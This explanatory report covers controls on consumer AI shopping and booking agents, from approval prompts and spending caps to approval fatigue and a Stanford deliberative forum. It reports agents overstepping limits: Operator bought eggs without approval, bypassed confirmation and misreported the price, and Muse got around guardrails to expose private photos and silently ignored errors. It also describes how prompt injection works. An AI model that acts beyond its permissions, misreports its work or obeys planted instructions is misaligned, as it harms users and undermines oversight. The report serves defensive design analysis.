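# Guardrails and user controls for AI agents that shop, book and run errands

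## What these agents do and where they can be controlled

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method. The language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into clicks, messages and payments. People use agents to compare internet plans, book trips, sort email and shop. The companies that sell agents must decide when an agent should ask before acting, what it may spend, what it may read and how to correct mistakes. Six companies took these questions to a public forum in the United States and India in 2025.

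A chatbot gives an answer and leaves the user to act on it, while an agent acts on the user's behalf. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) illustrates the difference with a plane ticket. A chatbot suggests routes, while an agent finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a language model combined with non-AI components that call and run external tools. A company can build checks into those components that do not depend on the model behaving well.

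Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) sorts AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the program prints what the model writes. At the second, the model picks between paths the developer laid out. At the third, it chooses a tool and the details to pass to it. At the fourth, it decides after each step whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Errands need at least the fourth level, because the next step depends on what the agent finds, such as which flights have seats left. Hugging Face argued that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over, and advised developers not to build fully autonomous agents. Products have nonetheless moved in that direction. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an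 agent for long projects that runs on the technology behind Codex, the company's coding agent.

### What consumer agents can do at the end of 2026

In January 2025, Hugging Face wrote that technology companies had held back from agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Less than two years later, several large companies offer agents that buy, book or send.

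OpenAI launched its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as always on, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs. On 2 December, OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay by card, started on 13 November but is available to fewer people. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that OpenAI limits it for now to adult subscribers of the more expensive Pro plan in the United States with eligible US cards.

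Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September. Muse can send emails, book travel and sell a car, and it connects to apps for payments, health, shopping and the smart home (Paul, 2026, *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*). Booking.com followed on 29 September with Lola, which books trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

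Websites can stop agents from doing tasks they are otherwise able to do. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, notes that some retailers and service providers ban agents outright. Others block them by accident. Pogorelec describes fraud filters that may decline an agent's legitimate purchase because shops tuned them to catch purchases that look automated.

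### One errand, call by call

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to move a Thursday flight to Friday morning, pay the fare difference if it comes to less than $150, and tell the traveller's sister the new arrival time. The agent might work through the errand like this:

1. Search the traveller's email for the booking confirmation, and find the airline and the booking reference.
2. Read Friday's calendar entries to see how early the traveller could leave.
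3. Open the airline's website and sign in.
4. List the Friday flights, with the cost of switching to each.
5. Change the booking to the 9:40 flight and pay $85.
6. Look up the sister's number in the contacts.
7. Send her a message with the new arrival time.

An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to an outside service, such as "send this email" or "pay this bill". Signing in to a website may take several calls, one for each click or field. To make a call, the model writes the name of a tool and the details it needs. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text. The model processes that result along with everything that came before, then writes the next request or stops.

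Two features of the chain affect how a company can control it. First, the traveller cannot approve the whole list of calls at the start, because the list does not exist yet. The $85 appears only once the agent has reached the airline's site. Second, the calls differ greatly in their lasting effects. Listing flights changes nothing. The payment moves money, though the airline may refund it. The message reaches the sister, who may have left for the airport by the time anyone notices a wrong date.

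### Where a control can sit

The traveller's first chance to control the agent comes before the errand begins. The traveller can connect the email account but not the photo library, cap spending at $150, and allow messages only to the sister. Existing products offer similar controls. Muse users choose which apps the agent connects to and can revoke access at any time, Paul reports, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "Custom Rules", which let users set preferences for what a dot may do. Such rules require no attention during the errand, but the traveller has to foresee the trouble, and few people setting up a travel budget will think to rule out, say, a nonrefundable fare.

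A control can also come immediately before an action, when the agent stops and shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse that one action. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers a browser that ChatGPT operates for the user on a remote computer. It says the system should ask before anything that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. OpenAI also tells users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, any change in price, and the action itself before they agree. By that test, the agent in the flight errand would stop before the $85 payment. It is less clear whether it would also stop before messaging the sister, since a text about an arrival time creates no commitment but can't be unsent once she has read it. A second model can also check the action at this point in place of the user, and OpenAI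 uses such an automated review in ChatGPT Work for important actions that involve connected tools.

While the agent is working, the user can watch it and stop it. OpenAI tells cloud browser users to halt the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong website or works with the wrong information. An earlier product required the user to supervise it on certain sites, a feature that OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* calls "watch mode". Having to watch partly defeats the purpose of an agent, since a traveller who has to follow every click could have rebooked the flight without one. Cloud browser tasks also continue after the user leaves the conversation. Watching depends, too, on the agent showing what is going on, because a user who glances at an agent that has failed silently will see no reason to stop it. According to Paul, a Meta employee who had Muse monitor for tickets that sell out quickly reported that it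 stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored other errors.

After the agent has acted, the remaining controls are a record of what it did, a way to undo it, and a refund where undoing fails. For the flight, that means a log of which emails the agent opened, the airline's cancellation terms, and the card issuer's procedure for disputed charges. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). These remedies work far better for money than for personal data, because a bank can return $85 but no procedure can make a stranger forget a home address. Nearly all the protection for personal data therefore has to come before the agent acts.

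### Overreach and prompt injection

Overreach means taking an action or reading data beyond the task the user gave. In the flight errand, the agent might upgrade the ticket to business class, or read the traveller's medical correspondence while searching for the booking.

In the best-known early case, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler described in February 2025 how Operator, OpenAI's agent at the time, spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Joshi reports that Operator had been asked only to find the cheapest eggs at a nearby shop. It bought them without approval and misreported the final price, although OpenAI had said that it required the user's confirmation. The control was therefore at the right point in the purchase process, but Operator bypassed it. The model and product have both changed since then, and a single case can't establish a failure rate.

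Newer reports concern data more than money. Paul writes that shortly before Muse's release, Meta employees described it uploading sensitive information without permission. In one case, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party got around its guardrails and exposed the person's private iCloud photos. Meta had already delayed the product from April to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president for AI products, said the agent had met the company's minimum requirements for safety and privacy, and that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake.

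Overreach is harder to identify when an agent acts unprompted. OpenAI advertises that a dot may find that a television the user recently bought is on sale for $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves. The approval covers only the refund request, but by then the dot has already looked through the user's purchases without a specific instruction. Whether that is overreach depends on what the user understood the general assignment to include.

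Prompt injection has a different cause, which is text planted in a page or message that an agent mistakes for an instruction. The traveller's inbox holds mail from strangers, and the search for a booking confirmation may pull some of it in. If one of those emails contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the model receives it through the same channel as the traveller's own request. Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". In an early test that Joshi cites, Anthropic blocked 88% of the injection attempts against its experimental Computer Use agent, and the rest succeeded. That figure predates April 2025 and does not describe any current product, but OpenAI still warns on its help page for ChatGPT agent that its safeguards do not eliminate all risks.

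To the traveller, the result of a prompt injection may look just like ordinary overreach, such as an odd payment or a message to an unknown address. But an instruction to spend carefully is less reliable against an injection, because the model receives the instruction and the planted text in the same form and may follow the planted text instead. A $150 cap that the payment software enforces applies whatever the model has read.

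### Company limits, user limits and defaults

A guardrail is a limit that the company, the law or the user sets on what an agent may do. A user control is a setting or button that lets the user permit, limit, stop or reverse the agent's actions. The two overlap. For example, a traveller who enters a spending cap on a settings page is using a user control to set a guardrail.

Michael and Roesner separate limits that a company applies to everyone from limits that each user sets. In their example, which would also fit the flight errand, a company might block an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That would suit the traveller rebooking with a large carrier, but not someone who wants the details sent to a specialist travel service for a booking, or someone who never wants them shared at all.

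There is still a strong case for uniform limits. They protect people who never open a settings page, and nobody can trick users into switching them off. ChatGPT agent, for example, is trained to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. But the company can lift such a limit as easily as it imposed it. In July 2026 the cloud browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, and tasks that needed either one stopped. By August OpenAI had added a secure form for signing in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that a review model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and that the password goes straight to the remote browser without exposing it to the main model. This replacement for the old limit may well be sound, but users had no say in it.

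A default is a setting that applies when the user has chosen nothing, so it falls between a fixed limit and a free choice. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, written for business customers, describes a default that requires a person's approval for actions that change something rather than only read it. The agent's author can relax this setting, and may not be the colleague who later uses the agent.

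Choosing a default is a product decision. Joshi writes that an agent takes harmful or unintended actions with too little human involvement, but loses its main value if it needs approval at every step. Extra prompts do not reliably improve safety because, as Michael and Roesner note, people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should.

The default is also a policy decision, because it sets the rules for everyone who leaves the settings alone. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If one in a hundred of them had an agent and never changed its settings, one default would determine what 12 million agents may do without asking. The default also affects people who never signed up and have no settings to change, such as the sister and the others whose names and messages are in the traveller's inbox.

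Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* observes that OpenAI has safeguards but ultimately leaves the tradeoff to users, who decide what information to give the agent. This is defensible for users who actually make that decision, since people's needs differ and the passport example shows what happens when a company ignores those differences. For other users, the company has already decided, and the law has not always protected them. Joshi pointed out in 2025 that most developers supplied their agents "as-is" and that the European Union had dropped a directive that would have let consumers sue over harm from AI.

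ChatGPT Wallet currently requires a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check for every purchase, and users cannot waive it. Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their buying over time. Once the wallet allows that, OpenAI will have to decide what a dot may spend when its user has given no instructions about spending.

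## How the choice between convenience, privacy and oversight is framed

People who argue about such defaults frame the choice differently. Some place agents on a scale from manual to autonomous. Others weigh the interruption from each prompt against the loss it prevents, ask whether information is going where it should, or sort actions by whether they are reversible. These framings give different answers for the flight errand because each omits a factor that another includes.

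### A single dial from manual to autonomous

The simplest framing is a dial, with the user doing everything at one end, the agent doing everything at the other, and the company picking a point in between. Hugging Face's five levels of agent autonomy fit this framing. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses them to examine how handing over more control affects 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. It concludes that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each level. For efficiency, both benefits and risks rise. An accurate agent saves more time when it works alone, but its mistakes can take a long time to find and fix.

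The dial is partly right about the flight errand, since a traveller who books the flight themselves won't be surprised by an upgrade to business class. But it is a poor guide to setting controls, because the whole errand sits at one point on it. The agent works at the fourth level whether it is listing flights, paying $85 or texting the sister. A $150 cap in the payment software rules out the worst financial outcome without changing that level. Turning the dial down does not always protect privacy either, since an agent that prepares the booking and leaves the last click to the traveller has read the same inbox as one that finishes the job. The dial also merges carrying out a purchase with having the authority to decide on it, which people keep separate in surveys.

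### What a prompt costs and what it saves

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treated the choice as a calculation. Its test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

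Leave asking aside for a moment. The software either acts or holds back, and the user either wants the action or does not, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user, and weighted it by its probability. Acting and holding back are equally good when the probability that the user wants the action equals

H / (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, and B is the benefit of acting when the user does, each compared with holding back. If H is three times B, the software should act only when it is more than 75% sure.

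Asking the user is usually less bothersome than taking an unwanted action and less helpful than taking a wanted one. This produces two thresholds for how likely the user is to want the action. The software does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Horvitz let users set both thresholds. He also pointed out that they should change with the user's attention, since an unwanted action does more harm to someone absorbed in other work.

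An agent on an errand already has a task, so the choice is mostly between going ahead and asking. Let p be the chance that the next action is unwanted and L the loss if it goes through. Without a prompt, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the user catches a share q of the unwanted actions, which leaves p × (1 − q) × L, and pays c, the cost of the interruption. The agent should therefore ask when

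p × q × L > c

These numbers only illustrate the scale. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports that people who approved each of an agent's 18 simulated actions took 142.1 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per prompt, and blocked 59.6% of the overreach, so q is about 0.6. At $20 an hour, 8 seconds of the user's time costs 4.4 cents. The values of p are invented, and L is the full price.

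| Action | p | L | p × q × L | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase for $25 | 5% | $25 | 75 cents | 4.4 cents | Yes |
| Purchase for $1 | 1% | $1 | 0.6 cents | 4.4 cents | No |
| Fare difference of $85 | 1% | $85 | 51 cents | 4.4 cents | Yes |

For the fare difference, asking is worthwhile as long as more than about one such payment in 1,150 is unwanted, so the result hardly depends on the guess about p.

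The time an interruption takes from the user matters more. Yan's participants had nothing else to do, but a real prompt may arrive during a meeting. If answering it takes more than 2 minutes and 15 seconds of the user's useful time, the agent should not ask about the $25 purchase. The rule also assumes that users never refuse something they need, but Yan's participants refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. At that rate, asking about the $25 purchase is still worthwhile unless a mistaken refusal costs more than about $12.60.

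### Attention runs out

A bigger difficulty is that q does not stay at 0.6. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a limit and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt. With a limit of 25 prompts, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw all 125 test actions, and 42% got through when the reviewer saw only 64% of the test actions. The simulation shows how more prompts can make an agent less safe, but Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so a company can't use the results to work out how many prompts people tolerate.

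Turan's two points can also be used to estimate the problem in dollars. Suppose a tiring user will later have to judge a $500 payment that has a 5% chance of being unwanted. One extra prompt beforehand costs 0.02 × 5% × $500, or 50 cents, in lost protection, on top of the 4.4 cents of time. Asking about the $25 purchase, which saves 75 cents, is still worthwhile, but it would not be with two such payments ahead. Whether to ask about one purchase therefore depends on what else the agent will ask about that day, which a rule applied to each prompt separately does not take into account.

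Evidence from real reviewers fits the pattern but doesn't prove the cause. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later parts of each person's record. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient across the board. But the agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust.

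Other users let the agent act without asking, which brings q to zero for everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this in 80 of the 290 reports it analysed.

Fatigue also distorts p. A company might estimate p from a user's past answers, assuming that someone who always approves small purchases wants them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners grant permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness and delivery pressure more than preference. An agent that learned from such approvals would wrongly conclude that the user was satisfied.

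Errands also involve chains of steps, which Horvitz's rule does not cover. If the agent misreads the booking at the start, the error carries through to the payment and then to the message to the sister. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks along a task to minimise total time, including time spent redoing work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. This suggests that a well-placed prompt can save the user time. In the flight errand, the natural place for one is just before the booking change, so the user can check the date, flight and price before the agent spends the $85 and sends the message.

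### Whether information goes where it belongs

L is easier to estimate for a purchase, which has a price, than for a disclosure, which has no agreed price. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity offers a way to judge disclosures without pricing them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains that, under this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in line with the norms of the setting it came from, not on secrecy or personal control over information. Judging a flow requires five parameters, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information may be passed on.

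Suppose the traveller's calendar for Friday shows a blood test at 7:15. The agent uses the entry to rule out the earliest flight, as the traveller would want. It then writes to the sister, "Landing at 12:30, couldn't come sooner because of the blood test." Both steps use the same information about the same person, but the message passes it to a new recipient and on different terms, because the traveller opened the calendar for planning and not for family news. The agent has spent no money and has sent only one message, to the person the traveller named.

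An agent that is allowed to read information is not necessarily allowed to share it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which belongs in a delivery order but not in a request for product support. Sharing less does not always protect privacy, either. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests agents on tasks that they can complete only by disclosing some information and withholding the rest. An agent that refused to give the airline the booking reference would be unable to change the traveller's Thursday flight and would protect nobody's privacy.

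The expected-cost rule can be applied to the blood test, but the result is not much use. With p at 1% and the earlier values for q and c, the agent should ask whenever the disclosure would cost the traveller more than $7.41, but that loss depends on the traveller's situation. It is nothing if the sister is driving the traveller to the clinic, while hardly any sum would cover it if the traveller is hiding an illness from the family. Yan's participants disagreed too. Of the 35 who set a standing rule for private information, 23 chose to be asked, 10 chose never to allow it and 2 chose to allow it.

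Contextual integrity also has a gap, because it depends on existing norms. Families have fairly settled expectations about medical news, though even these vary between families. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services at once, which makes the relevant contexts and norms hard to identify in advance. Some researchers want to revise the theory for agents, and others want to replace it. Memory adds to the difficulty, as in an example from *Beyond Disclosure* where information a user gave while seeking health advice later appears in an email drafted to a colleague. The company that runs the agent also receives the information, which matters if the agent serves the platform's interests. The theory can be used to identify an inappropriate flow of information, but not to decide how many interruptions are justified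 to prevent one.

### What can be undone

Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed is easier to put into practice. The agent goes ahead with what it can undo and asks the user before doing anything else. Under this rule, it would ask before sending the message to the sister, and whether it asks before changing the booking would depend on the airline's terms.

Reversibility lowers L in the expected-cost rule, because L should count only the loss that remains after any remedy. If the airline would refund the $85 in full after ten minutes of the traveller's effort, valued at $20 an hour, L falls from $85 to $3.33. With p at 1%, a prompt then saves 2 cents and costs 4.4, so the agent should go ahead without asking. But this assumes that the traveller notices the mistake in time. If half of such mistakes go unnoticed, L rises to about $44 and the agent should ask. An undo button is therefore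 of little use unless the traveller is clearly told what the agent did.

Sorting actions by reversibility also goes wrong in less obvious cases. No one can take back information once an agent has read it and passed it on, even though reading changes nothing and so looks like the most reversible action. A traveller who switches flights and then wants the original seat back may find it gone or more expensive. Conversely, a text saying "landed" is irreversible but hardly deserves a confirmation prompt.

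### How much harm to accept

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should stop short of the fifth and highest level of autonomy, where an agent can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They see no clear benefit in that last step and many foreseeable harms. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. They accept semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

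Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest against agents that can remove their own limits. A $150 cap protects the traveller only while the agent cannot rewrite the software that enforces it. The argument is less useful for the flight errand, which does not require the agent to rewrite that software. The researchers concluded that risk rises steadily with autonomy after sorting claims from research, marketing and news coverage. They did not count incidents at each level of autonomy, so their conclusion is a reasoned judgement.

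Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They add that if companies treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, approvals from tired supervisors may reward plans that are easy to skim. They still want people to oversee agents, but they want developers to design for those people's limits.

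Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, puts more weight on what people gain. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) reports that when Politico asked him in an October interview how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from Anthropic's, he said the technology's benefits, and the agency it gives people, make it worth accepting "some bad things happening". He would not give up those gains for a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He was speaking about AI and its regulation in general, not about shopping agents. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he ruled out accepting the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

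Simple arithmetic supports part of Altman's position on everyday errands. An agent that makes the $1 purchase without asking costs its user a cent on average and saves time worth more than that. Asking every time would not eliminate the harm, since Yan's participants let through about four in ten of the actions that went beyond the task.

The appeal to agency is harder to apply. It is a good reason to let travellers choose their own thresholds, as LookOut's users could. Views of risk certainly differ. When Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in different roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. But a loose default does nothing for the agency of people who never chose it, or for the sister, who bears some of the risk and gets none of the convenience. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) raises the same objection on a larger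 scale, writing that nobody elected Altman to make this choice, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll concerned the industry as a whole, so it can't show how many prompts people want when they rebook a flight.

The two positions are closer on errands than they sound. Both reject a serious loss of control, and both could allow an agent to change a booking. OpenAI's wallet, which requires a check on every purchase, is stricter than Altman's remark might suggest. The two sides disagree about the burden of proof. Mitchell and colleagues want to see a benefit before people give up more control, while Altman would let people go ahead and have society build resilience along the way. Neither view justifies a harm that a company could prevent with almost no downside for the user.

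### Controls that cost the user little

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public views on AI, distinguishes inherent tradeoffs from unnecessary ones. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the tradeoff between oversight and effort as inherent, but says better methods can provide more accountability while taking less time.

A cumulative spending cap limits an agent's total spending without adding approval prompts. The user sets it once, and if that takes 30 seconds, the time is worth about 17 cents at $20 an hour, however many purchases follow. In the simulated attacks in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always succeeded without a cumulative limit and never succeeded with one. The cap does not prevent bad purchases that stay below it.

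Software can also check facts that require no judgement, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend as a supplement to human review. Before the agent texts the sister, an ordinary program can compare the date and arrival time in the message with the airline's confirmation. This catches the most likely serious mistake in the errand without any effort from the traveller. Limiting the email search to messages from airlines is nearly as easy and keeps the agent away from medical letters and mail from most strangers, but the search will occasionally fail because a travel agency sent the confirmation.

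For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If the user does nothing, the agent continues. Where a prompt is still necessary, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. That would help a tired traveller see that the message deserves a closer look than the seat selection.

Screening actions by risk, so that only the doubtful ones reach the user, is more promising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in May that this was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product in its survey used it. Products have since moved towards it. ChatGPT Work has its automated review, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "Auto Mode", which the company introduced partly to reduce approval fatigue. However, screening depends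 on how well the reviewing model identifies doubtful actions. In the blood test example, a program can confirm that 12:30 is the right arrival time, but it is up to the traveller whether the sister may know why the traveller did not come sooner. If the agent does not ask, it will follow the company's default.

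## What a public forum in the United States and India concluded

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on what AI agents should do for their users and within what limits. They supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were cautious about high-stakes medical and financial ones. They were more open to the high-stakes tasks if the agent protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised the forum with six companies. It used Deliberative Polling, a method that surveys a representative sample before and after participants receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issues and question experts.

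### How Deliberative Polling works

James Fishkin, who directs the lab, introduced Deliberative Polling in the 1990s. An ordinary poll records what people think even if they have never considered the subject. Fishkin wanted to know what the public would think after considering it under "good conditions", with balanced information and a fair hearing for opposing arguments. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports more than 50 in-person events between 1990 and 2017, on subjects from energy policy in Texas to a change in Mongolia's constitution. A typical event brought 200 to 300 people together for several days, and the travel, venues and trained moderators made the method expensive. The lab now runs many of its polls on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a website that Gelauff and colleagues helped to build.

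The organisers first recruit a sample that resembles the population, choosing people as randomly as they can, and survey everyone in it. Participants then receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Because these materials affect the rest of the process, the organisers ask outsiders to check them for balance.

Participants then meet in small groups, usually of 8 to 15 people. On the platform, they meet by video without a human moderator. The software assigns people to rooms at random as they arrive, displays the arguments for the current proposal and manages a queue of speakers. Each turn lasts 45 seconds by default, and anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds to ask for clarification or report a technical problem. A group that has finished with a proposal can vote to move on. AI transcribes the discussion, tracks which arguments the group has neglected and flags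 abusive language to human supervisors.

Nobody asks the group to agree, and the software does not correct false statements. Both rules come from the lab's guidelines for human moderators, who must stay neutral. Leaving false statements uncorrected is a drawback when the subject is a new technology. If someone says that banks always refund an agent's mistakes, the error goes uncorrected unless another participant or an expert challenges it.

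Participants usually spend the last 15 minutes of a session writing questions for a panel of experts. They propose questions, improve the wording together and rank them. The platform combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Suppose ten people rank questions A, B and C, with two points for first place and one for second. Six people rank them A, B, C, and four rank them B, C, A. A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4, so B wins even though most of the group put A first. The method favours questions that nearly everyone finds worthwhile. The group then votes again for a second question, and the experts answer questions from all the rooms in a joint session.

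Finally, participants take the survey again. Comparing the two surveys shows how opinion changed, but the change may have other causes. If a story about a runaway shopping agent breaks between the surveys, people may become more cautious whether or not they attended. Many Deliberative Polls therefore include a control group, which takes both surveys and skips everything in between. The estimated effect of deliberation is

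(T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where T is support among participants, C is support in the control group, and the numbers mark the first and second surveys. In an invented example, support for agents that pay bills rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 41% to 47% in the control group. The effect is 15 − 6, or 9 percentage points. The lab used such a comparison in October 2025 for Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which set 202 US participants against a control group of 273.

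A control group does not remove every bias, because people who attend hours of discussion may differ from people who only fill in surveys. Gelauff and colleagues describe a design from Norway that addresses this by having two groups deliberate on different topics, so each could serve as the other's control.

### The November 2025 forum

The forum started with four companies: Meta, PayPal, the software company Oracle and Cohere, which develops AI for businesses. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash joined later, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026).

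Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Center for Democracy and Technology, CIP, and academics from Ashoka University and the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur among those who vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of the vetters also sat on the expert panels. CIP also advised the group of companies, and the organisers planned to draw on its Global Dialogues surveys. These overlapping roles do not show that the briefing was slanted, but a reader would need the briefing itself to judge its balance.

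According to Gelauff and colleagues, the organisers assigned 535 people to 68 rooms, in English and Hindi, for two sessions totalling 2.5 hours. Participants spent 903 hours in the rooms altogether, or about 1 hour 40 minutes for each person assigned, so many must have left early or missed a session. The lab reports a lower number of participants because it usually counts only people who completed both surveys.

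Dividing the 903 hours by the 88 hours for which rooms were scheduled gives an average of about ten people in a room at once. If the rooms kept the usual settings, writing questions and listening to recorded instructions took about 20 minutes of each 75-minute session. The remaining 55 minutes would give each person five or six minutes to speak, or about seven turns. That is enough to react to a proposal and hear some objections, but hardly enough to work through how an agent should behave in a dozen situations.

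A software fault also affected the forum. The platform normally prompts people who have been silent for about three minutes, sometimes by showing them an argument that their group has neglected. From February 2025 to February 2026, it recorded these prompts as displayed, but participants never saw them. Quiet people in the November rooms therefore got less encouragement than the organisers intended, though the speaking queue and the time limit still restrained talkative people.

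Gelauff and colleagues summarise two experiments that offer some reassurance. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial of audio-only discussions in Nepal mostly confirmed the result in May 2025, during the months when the prompts were missing. But similar shifts in average opinion don't show that quiet people were heard equally.

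### What the participants wanted

Stanford and Meta have published summaries that give the direction of each finding but not the percentages, question wordings or sizes of change, so readers cannot tell from them whether a majority was 55% or 90%. Meta links to a longer Stanford report, and the Stanford lab invites people to contact Alice Siu, its associate director, for a briefing.

Meta writes that participants supported agents for repetitive or lower-risk work and were cautious about "complex high-risk medical or financial tasks". That wording doesn't cover every task involving money. In the flight errand, listing Friday's flights is clearly the kind of work participants supported, while the $85 payment is financial but neither complex nor very risky. A company can't tell from this finding whether people want an approval prompt for a small purchase, but it has better grounds for requiring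 one before an agent moves someone's savings.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also reports that "in deliberation" people were open to higher-risk uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as approval before an action becomes final. A single scale from manual to autonomous doesn't capture this well, because participants could accept an agent doing nearly all the work on an important task as long as they made the final decision. It is unclear from this statement whether support rose between the two surveys or people only expressed this view during the discussions.

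Final approval cannot replace the privacy safeguards, because the agent has already read the user's inbox by the time it asks. A product that offered only an approval prompt would meet half of the participants' conditions.

Participants consistently prioritized knowing when they were dealing with an agent. This matters to people who receive an agent's messages. The traveller's sister, for example, may answer a text differently if she knows that software wrote it and will process her reply. Telling her takes a few words, so this is one of the easier requests to meet, although some users may not want their relatives to know that they delegate family messages.

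People in both countries also preferred culturally tailored agents to standardised ones. They wanted the agent to ask about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language data. For example, Hindi has a respectful word for "you", *aap*, and a more familiar one, *tum*, and an agent that texts the traveller's sister in Hindi has to choose between them. It can't tell from the traveller's location in Delhi how the siblings speak to each other, and a wrong guess could make the message sound cold or rude.

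An agent that asks requires more effort from the user than one that infers, so participants here accepted some inconvenience in exchange for accuracy and control. The burden can be small if the agent asks once and remembers the answer. But a user has many relationships and unwritten rules, and an agent that asked about all of them would become tiresome. The summaries do not indicate how many such questions participants would tolerate.

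The discussions also showed a need for better public understanding of what agents can do. The companies could see this as a reason to educate people so that they are more willing to use their products. It is equally a reason for caution about the other findings, since people who are unsure what an agent can do will also be unsure which of its tasks are risky.

### The case for considered opinion

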